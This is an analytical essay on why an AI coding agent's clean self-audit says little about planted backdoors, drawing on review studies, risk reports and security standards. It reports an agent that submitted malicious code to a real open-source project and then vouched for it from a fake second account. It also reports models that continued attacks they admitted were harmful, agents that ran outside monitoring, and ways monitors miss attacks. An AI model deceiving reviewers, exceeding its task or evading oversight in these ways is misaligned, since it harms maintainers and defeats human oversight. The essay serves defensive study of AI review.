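A clean self-audit is almost no evidence against a planted backdoor if whatever led the model to plant it also affects the audit. An honest reviewer may miss a mistake but has no reason to leave out one it finds. A model that planted a flaw on purpose can already locate it, but because the model also writes the audit report, it can leave the flaw out.

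### One backdoor in 100 changes

Suppose that 1% of changes contain a backdoor. The real share is unknown and probably far lower, but 1% keeps the arithmetic simple. An independent auditor finds 80% of the backdoors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the clean changes. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 have a backdoor. The auditor passes 20 of these, along with 8,910 of the 9,900 clean changes. The chance that a change with a clean report has a backdoor is therefore

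20 / (20 + 8,910) = 0.22%,

down from 1% before the audit.

Now suppose the author audits its own changes. It always passes its own backdoors and otherwise behaves exactly like the independent auditor. The chance is then

100 / (100 + 8,910) = 1.11%.

The share of backdoored changes is slightly higher among those that passed the audit than it was before, because the audit held back 990 clean changes and no backdoors. A test on accidental flaws couldn't distinguish the two auditors, since they differ only in how they treat planted flaws.

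A developer usually won't know which kind of auditor they have. Let *s* be the probability that the cause of a backdoor also makes the auditor pass it, and let *r* be the auditor's recall when it doesn't. The auditor then passes a backdoor with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*).

The table shows the chance that a change with a clean report has a backdoor, again assuming that 1% of changes have one and that 10% of the rest trigger false alarms.

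| Chance of a shared cause (*s*) | Recall of 80% | Recall of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 0.45% | 0.29% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.56% |
| 100% | 1.11% | 1.11% |

With a 50% chance of a shared cause, using a much more skilled auditor lowers the risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. Keeping the weaker auditor and removing the shared cause lowers it to 0.22%. No one has a good estimate of *s* for real agents, so we can't calculate how much a clean self-audit is worth. If a self-audit does report a backdoor, a developer can check the finding without having to trust the agent.

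### Shared causes without a shared plan

The same tampered training data, planted instructions or compromised tool can affect the author and the auditor separately, so *s* can be high even if they don't coordinate.

| Source of the backdoor | Fresh session with the same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the earlier conversation | gone | gone |
| Instructions in the project's files | still there if the reviewer opens those files | still there, but the model may not follow them |
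| Tampered training data | still in the weights | gone, unless the model trained on the same data |
| Compromised tool | still there | still there |

Developers can't easily check a model's training data, and even the company that trained the model may not be certain that the data is clean. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) says the company can't definitively rule out data poisoning or other deliberate sabotage of training. The company's automatic filters cover much of the training data but not all.

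A reviewer that sees only the changed lines may avoid instructions in the project's files, but it also can't see surrounding code that it may need to understand the change. Leniency is also a problem, even when no model has a hidden aim. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model that is lenient toward its own work can have the same effect as one that colludes with the code's author.

### Trusting the people and the tools

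The worry about compromised tools is the oldest of these. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson used the example of a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A compromised compiler could add a backdoor to a login program while translating it. It could also add the same behaviour to every new version of the compiler. The written code of both programs would look clean, so nobody could find the backdoor by reading it.

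Thompson asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program is free of hidden malicious code, and answered, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." A clean audit is such a statement. When an agent wrote the software, following Thompson's advice means deciding whether to trust the model's training and the company behind it, and most developers can inspect neither.

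In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler described a partial defence, which is to rebuild a suspect compiler from its source code with a second compiler and compare the results bit by bit. This test can expose the tampering unless the second compiler has been compromised in a matching way. A second model can help in code review for the same reason, and both methods depend on a low *s*.

Trust in people can fail too. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most versions of the Linux operating system include, and published a warning on 29 March. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had put it there after contributing to the project for more than two years and becoming one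 of its maintainers, the people who approve changes.

The backdoor had by then reached mainly test versions of Linux, so few ordinary users had it. Freund found it while measuring the speed of other software, not auditing XZ Utils, when he followed up a result he couldn't explain. His finding was independent evidence in the sense of the calculation above, because the person who planted the backdoor had no influence over what Freund measured or whether he reported it.

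### A reviewer invented by the author

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project and then wrote a favourable review of it under another name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had told agents to break into a simulated network, given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

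In the most serious run, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through an open-source project called myNetwork. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent opened a pull request containing malicious code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and warned the maintainer. The agent argued with Demir in the discussion, then used a second account it had created to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the change.

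Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer rejected the change.

The second account's review was worthless as evidence because the same author wrote the review and the code. A coding agent's self-audit has the same weakness, although the reader at least knows who wrote it. The case also shows that a model from the same developer as the agent's can help expose planted code. Demir's Claude session had a different task and wasn't trying to get the change approved. SC Media doesn't name the model he used, so it is unclear whether it had the same weights as the agent's.

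AISI later investigated whether models would admit that such an attack was harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the malicious change. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

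After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

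These results are mildly encouraging for self-audits, since models about to do the opposite often still gave a sound answer to a direct question. A model asked specifically about harm during a review might therefore object to code that it would submit while trying to finish a task. However, the researchers asked about the target of the attack, not whether the code contained a backdoor. A model with a lasting reason to protect its backdoor might answer differently.

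The agent's explanations could also mislead a reviewer. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing the maintainer wasn't real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in an earlier incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning seemed to justify it.

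### What people look at after an automated review

An automated review can also change how people examine the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers, all but one of them working professionally, do 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and errors in logic. The developers started a third of the reviews from nothing, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem but presented as automated.

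| Starting point | Problems reported per review (average) | Planted problems found (median) | Different lines commented on, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier review | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| Review by GPT-4 | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Review listing every planted problem | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who used them found 50%. They would have found roughly 71% if they had kept GPT-4's findings and searched the rest of the code as well as they did unaided, which would have caught about half of the remaining 58%. They mostly stayed on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on, and the extra problems they reported were generally minor. The reviews didn't save them time or make them more confident.

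The developers did no worse overall with the automated review, but their findings depended much more on it. An automated reviewer that misses a planted flaw may therefore also draw people's attention to other parts of the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments.

The experiment doesn't measure the effect of a clean report, because every automated review in it contained comments that pointed developers to particular lines. Without comments, developers might search the whole program or assume there was nothing to find. The planted problems were also general defects rather than backdoors, and a current model would probably find more of them than GPT-4 did.

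Anthropic's newer report on Opus 4.6 describes a similar loss of caution within the company. Its coding agent usually asks a person before running a command that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic writes that this check appears weak, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop expecting a bad one. Most users also let the agent change code without asking. Planted backdoors are presumably even rarer than harmful commands, so a long run of clean audits could make people less careful in the same way.

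### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to worry about code its models write. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Since 2025, the company has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The February 2026 report includes a scenario in which Opus 4.6 plants backdoors that staff would be unlikely to notice but later models could easily find and use. Anthropic kept this scenario in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview.

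The February report relies on more than AI review. Anthropic first argues that its tests found no sign of goals that would lead Opus 4.6 to make many such attempts. People also review code before it enters the company's shared projects, and a Claude model checks for obvious vulnerabilities and for differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Ordinary security measures, such as limits on network traffic, could stop someone from using a backdoor that every reviewer had missed. Anthropic rates each of these protections as moderate.

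In February, Anthropic's staff mostly used Opus 4.6, while the Claude model that reviewed pull requests was Opus 4.5. This is cross-model review, but the two models are closely related. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous goals because its training and abilities are so similar to those of Opus 4.5, which had behaved well in wide use. The argument is reasonable, but the same similarity makes Opus 4.5 a less independent reviewer, because a training fault in Opus 4.6 might also be present in Opus 4.5.

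Anthropic uses Claude models to score its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. It trusts those models mainly because people spent dozens of hours checking their output, and also because of Opus 4.5's record in real use. This is a sounder basis than asking the models whether they are trustworthy, but the people checking can catch a biased score only if they can recognise one.

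Another Claude monitor watched the agents' actions and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second Claude model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The first monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and did better on three smaller sets. However, these tests did not include the second model. If it wrongly discarded half of the real attacks that the first monitor flagged, the two together would catch only about 46%.

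By August 2026, the number of cases people read each week had risen to about 50, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document. Anthropic had also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents such as the one at AISI. In one case the blogger describes, agents ran outside the monitoring, and staff learned about them only because one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was an accident but has no monitoring record to confirm that.

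The August document includes Claude's review of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for this review. Such a review could find an error the staff had missed. If it found nothing wrong with the company's account of the risk from Mythos 5, that would be only weak evidence that the account is right, for the same reason as with any other clean self-audit.

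Outside reviewers have less of this problem. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. They agreed with its overall assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR saw material that the public versions leave out, so other readers can't fully check its judgement.

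### How often do models plant backdoors unprompted?

There is very little evidence that models plant backdoors unprompted. No well-documented public case shows a coding agent secretly adding a backdoor to its user's project after an ordinary request. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that neither its monitors nor its staff had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it studies. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* reports that AISI gave four Claude models safety research tasks where they could have undermined the work, and none did so unprompted.

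The myNetwork case is the closest to an exception, since nobody told Mythos 5 to put malicious code into that project. But its task was to hack a network, its usual safeguards were off, and the project belonged to a stranger. AISI isn't sure how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In a separate security test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, believing this was part of a simulation (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). Both cases show that a current model can plant malicious code to complete a task, but not how often an agent would do so during everyday programming.

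Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for other incidents across about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems and nothing else as serious. Because it looked for models that had reached the internet, it could have missed a backdoor in an ordinary program. An earlier, smaller search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of relevant transcripts, including one of the four incidents.

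Finding no backdoors is much better evidence against many backdoors than against one. If reviewers had an independent 10% chance of catching each backdoor, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰). Anthropic similarly argues that catching even a small share of attempts would alert the company to look for the rest. The absence of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that models don't plant backdoors routinely, but the same reviewers would miss a single backdoor 90% of the time. If whatever caused the backdoors also affects the reviewers, their chances of catching each one are no longer independent, and they could miss all 20.

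## Do human reviewers do better?

Human reviewers don't reliably do better. In one experiment, developers missed most vulnerabilities when nobody mentioned security and nearly half when somebody did. No published test seems to have had people and current AI models search the same code for the same vulnerabilities, so we can't say which would find more. But even a person who misses many vulnerabilities can improve on an AI review by knowing what the system is for and catching flaws the model misses.

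### What developers find when they look

In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including one that lets an attacker's input change a database query. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. As with AI models, some of the difference between reviewers may come from how readily they report doubtful findings.

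Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much it matters whether reviewers know to look for security problems. They had 150 developers review 160 lines of Java that registered new users on a website. About seven in ten of the developers had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. The program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

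One group was simply told to review the code. The other three were told to look for security problems, and two of these also received a checklist.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
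| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

With the request, the detection rate for the two flaws together rose from 12% to 54%, about 4.4 times as high. Braz and colleagues write that the request made developers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio.

The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the planted flaws. Many of the developers who missed the MD5 flaw said they didn't know enough to recognise it. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws before reading the checklist, so expert reviewers may do much better than these averages, though two people are too few to show by how much.

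Similarly, the AI agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment seldom mentioned a memory flaw until the researchers asked about bugs.

Even a direct warning doesn't always help developers find a flaw. In an earlier experiment, some developers missed a flaw, and researchers then told them it was there. Many found it after the warning, but 60 still couldn't.

These experiments may be a poor guide to everyday review. The developers in *Less is More* had never seen the program, while most reviewers know the project they work on. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

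A second reviewer helps, but it can take several to be fairly sure of catching a flaw. If 46% of developers find the password in the log, there is a 71% chance that at least one of two randomly chosen developers working separately will find it (1 − 0.54²). It would take five developers to reach 95%. Braz and colleagues cite the 2013 study's warning that manual review could be impractical for this reason.

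### How often reviewers look

In ordinary projects, reviewers seldom raise security. *SeRe* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models to search 373,824 GitHub reviews and identified 6,732 of them, or 1.8%, as security-related. It also cites research that found a share of 1% among comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. A low share is partly expected, because many changes have nothing to do with security, but Zhao and colleagues also blame a lack of expertise and the low priority reviewers give security. The Chromium research found early signs that reviews by more than two people were better at catching security problems.

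People may look even less closely at code from agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real developers' conversations with coding agents, found that agents rarely express uncertainty and that their errors are usually found only when the user inspects the output. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Semgrep's static analyser found vulnerabilities in changes left to the agent at about 3.8 times the rate in code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate in code that people and agents wrote together. The developers chose which work to hand over, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

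### Leaked credentials in agents' pull requests

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined what review catches in real pull requests by coding agents. They studied 16,112 file changes from 4,022 pull requests, concentrating on files where mistakes are especially risky, such as server settings and scripts. Two language models searched the changes for patterns that suggest a security risk. Nearly all the critical findings were credentials, such as passwords and access keys, written directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can use them.

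Of 272 suspected credentials, 74 were genuine. Automated and human review together missed 60 of these (81.1%) before the code became part of the project. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 88%.

The other 14 credentials drew warnings, but a chart on the researchers' poster attributes them all to automated tools, so it gives no example of a human reviewer warning about a credential. The chart labels the remaining 60 credentials "silently removed", which suggests that somebody may have noticed some of them and removed them without comment. It is therefore safer to read the 81.1% as the share that drew no recorded warning than as the share nobody noticed.

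Leaked credentials are also an unusual kind of flaw because a tool can find many of them by searching for text that looks like a key. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well people or tools would notice a missing permission check.

People introduced 50 of the 74 genuine credentials (67.6%), and agents introduced the other 24. These figures are shares of the leaks, not rates per line of code, so they don't show that people are more careless. People are also more likely to have a real password to leak. But a self-audit that covered only the agent's own lines would have missed about two-thirds of these leaks.

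In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers worked for about five hours with an AI agent that was sabotaging their project. 94% didn't detect the sabotage, partly because they reviewed little of the code. When a monitor warned developers about the malicious code, 56% accepted it anyway.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment on automated reviews, unaided developers did slightly better than GPT-4. The comparison is rough because most of the planted problems were unrelated to security and GPT-4 is now an old model.

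A newer test at Airbnb used real vulnerabilities but didn't include human reviewers. For *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) collected 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability into the company's code. Airbnb had merged all 40 before outside bug hunters, hired security testers or its own engineers reported the flaws.

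Three models reviewed each pull request without knowing whether it contained a flaw. In a separate test, they searched the project for 49 known vulnerabilities, starting from a list of files. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on each model's findings would have largely fixed the known flaw.

| Model | Found when reviewing the pull request (%) | Found when searching the project (%) |
|---|---|---|
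| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5 | 71.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5 | 36.7 |

GPT-5.5 caught 21 of 40 flaws that had got past whatever checks Airbnb used at the time. The test excludes every flaw those checks caught before merging, so their recall on it is zero by definition, and the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is better than they were. However, the test favours people in one respect, because it includes only flaws that somebody eventually reported, often with more time than a reviewer has and a running system to attack.

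The result is better evidence that AI review can add to an existing process. If the process catches a share *h* of flaws and the model catches a share *a* of the rest, together they catch

*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

If the existing process caught half of all flaws, for example, adding GPT-5.5 would raise the total to about 76%. The test did not measure false alarms, so the amount of time they would waste is unknown. GPT-5.5 also judged its own reviews, which may have favoured it. Because the test covered only 40 pull requests, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri treat only one gap in the table as firmly established, the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

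The models' logs show how a review can end with no findings. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 reported no findings without opening any files beyond the change it was given. Most of these changes were small, such as a new switch for turning on a feature. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identified suspicious code, found a permission check on a similar function nearby, and treated the check as covering both. In another case, it described a way round the permission system as merely unconventional code. GPT-5.5 reviewed the same code and found that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user.

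### Time and cost

An AI review is far cheaper than a human one. *SecureReviewer* (2025) reports figures for a related task, preparing examples of security review comments to train a model. Experts needed 8 to 10 minutes to check each example. Checking 351 examples took 98 person-hours, or about 17 minutes per example, presumably because more than one expert checked each. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, that costs $17 per example. GPT-4o screened 13,611 candidate examples and refined 4,089 for about $46, or roughly a quarter of a cent for each example screened or refined.

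The cost gap is smaller for an actual search, because an agent has to read much more code. The searches by Snyk and Echo cost from a few cents for a small application to about $300 for three open-source projects. Somebody also has to check the findings, so many false alarms can make a cheap review expensive.

People can also review only so much code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, is a set of security rules for companies that handle card payments. Its guidance describes code review as tiring and most effective when people review small amounts at a time. Agents can produce code much faster than people can review it this way, so a team may need to save its reviewers' attention for the riskiest changes.

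### What a person adds

Braz and colleagues did not ask 33 of the developers about security, and only one of those 33 found the password in the log. That developer worked at a bank that emailed staff warnings about logging sensitive data, such as card numbers. The developer had learned this rule at work, and it did not appear anywhere in the program.

This kind of knowledge matters most for permissions. In the earlier invoice page example, someone who works with customers knows that one customer must never see another's invoices. At Airbnb, someone who knows what a new switch turns on has a reason to look beyond the single line that adds it.

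People can give some of this knowledge to a model in writing. When Airbnb had the models search the whole project, it gave them examples of flaws common at the company and told them to check the access controls at every entry point. All three models found a larger share of the flaws in that test than in the pull requests. But they also had a list of files to start from, and the task was different, so we can't tell how much the examples helped.

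A person with low recall can still be useful if they find what the model misses. Suppose again that 40 of 100 changes are vulnerable, and that an AI reviewer catches 28 of them without any false alarms. It passes 72 changes, of which 12 are vulnerable, or one in six. A person who finds only the same 28 has a recall of 70% but leaves that rate unchanged. Now suppose a person finds six of the 12 and would have found none of the 28. Their recall on all 40 is only 15%, but after their review 6 of the remaining 66 changes are vulnerable, or one in eleven.

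No one has measured how much the vulnerabilities that people miss overlap with those that current models miss. There is some reason to expect them to differ, because people get tired and assume that a colleague has already checked, while a model's weak spots come largely from its training. The Airbnb flaws are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 caught 21 that had got past the company's checks, but it missed 19, all of which people had reported, sometimes with the help of tools. A person who reads the AI's review first may catch fewer of the flaws it missed, because people tend to stay on the lines it mentions.

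A person can also be accountable for a decision. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* call for companies to log and monitor what an AI system does and to hold an individual person responsible for it. This can clarify whose job it is to look for flaws, though it doesn't make anyone better at spotting them. One developer who missed the MD5 flaw told Braz and colleagues, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If the agent's self-audit is the only other assessment, a reviewer who thinks this way leaves the decision to the agent that wrote the code.

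### Rules against approving your own work

Many organisations have rules that stop people from approving their own work. One set of rules, SLSA, doesn't let AI agents act as the second party at its highest level. The relevant parts of two other widely used standards don't mention AI agents.

SLSA is a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way from developer to user. Version 1.2 of SLSA's *Source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch at Source Level 4. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an approval from an agent such as Claude Ship doesn't count towards the two.

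If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people must review it. If a developer submits the agent's code, the developer counts as one of the two, so only one other person must review it. If the developer submits the code without reading it, only one person may read it. The approval must also cover the final version, so people must review any changes an agent makes during the review.

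SLSA lets an organisation allow "trusted robots", automated programs that act only in defined situations, to merge changes without two reviewers. Its examples are a bot that updates a project's outside packages and bots that move code between projects. The exception requires that no single person can alter the program's identity or code. A coding agent might meet that condition and still follow instructions that one person has hidden in a file, so the exception would be a poor fit for an agent that writes new features.

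PCI DSS has a stricter rule for human review, but a company can avoid it by using automated review. Requirement 6.2.3.1 requires manual reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and review techniques. A manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must then approve the change, so a manual review involves at least three people when a person wrote the code.

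When an agent writes the code, it is less clear who counts as the author. The developer who asked for the code could review it if the agent is the author, but somebody else has to review it if the developer is.

However, requirement 6.2.3 allows companies to review code manually, automatically or both, and the rule about a separate reviewer applies only to manual reviews. Read literally, the requirement would let an AI agent review its own code as an automated process, although an assessor might not accept that. Version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024, and the Council was still collecting comments on it in July 2026, according to Malone's *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (2026).

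The US standards agency NIST includes separation of duties in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, updated in August 2025 with release 5.2.0). The control, AC-5, is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", according to the official discussion reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. Each organisation decides which duties to separate, so AC-5 applies to writing and approving code only if the organisation lists them.

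Giving an author agent and a reviewer agent separate accounts doesn't provide the protection AC-5 is meant to give. Two employees have to agree to cheat, but two sessions of a model with tampered training data could plant and pass the same backdoor without communicating. A company might still argue that the agents comply because they have different roles, since AC-5 allows organisations to divide work among "different individuals or roles".
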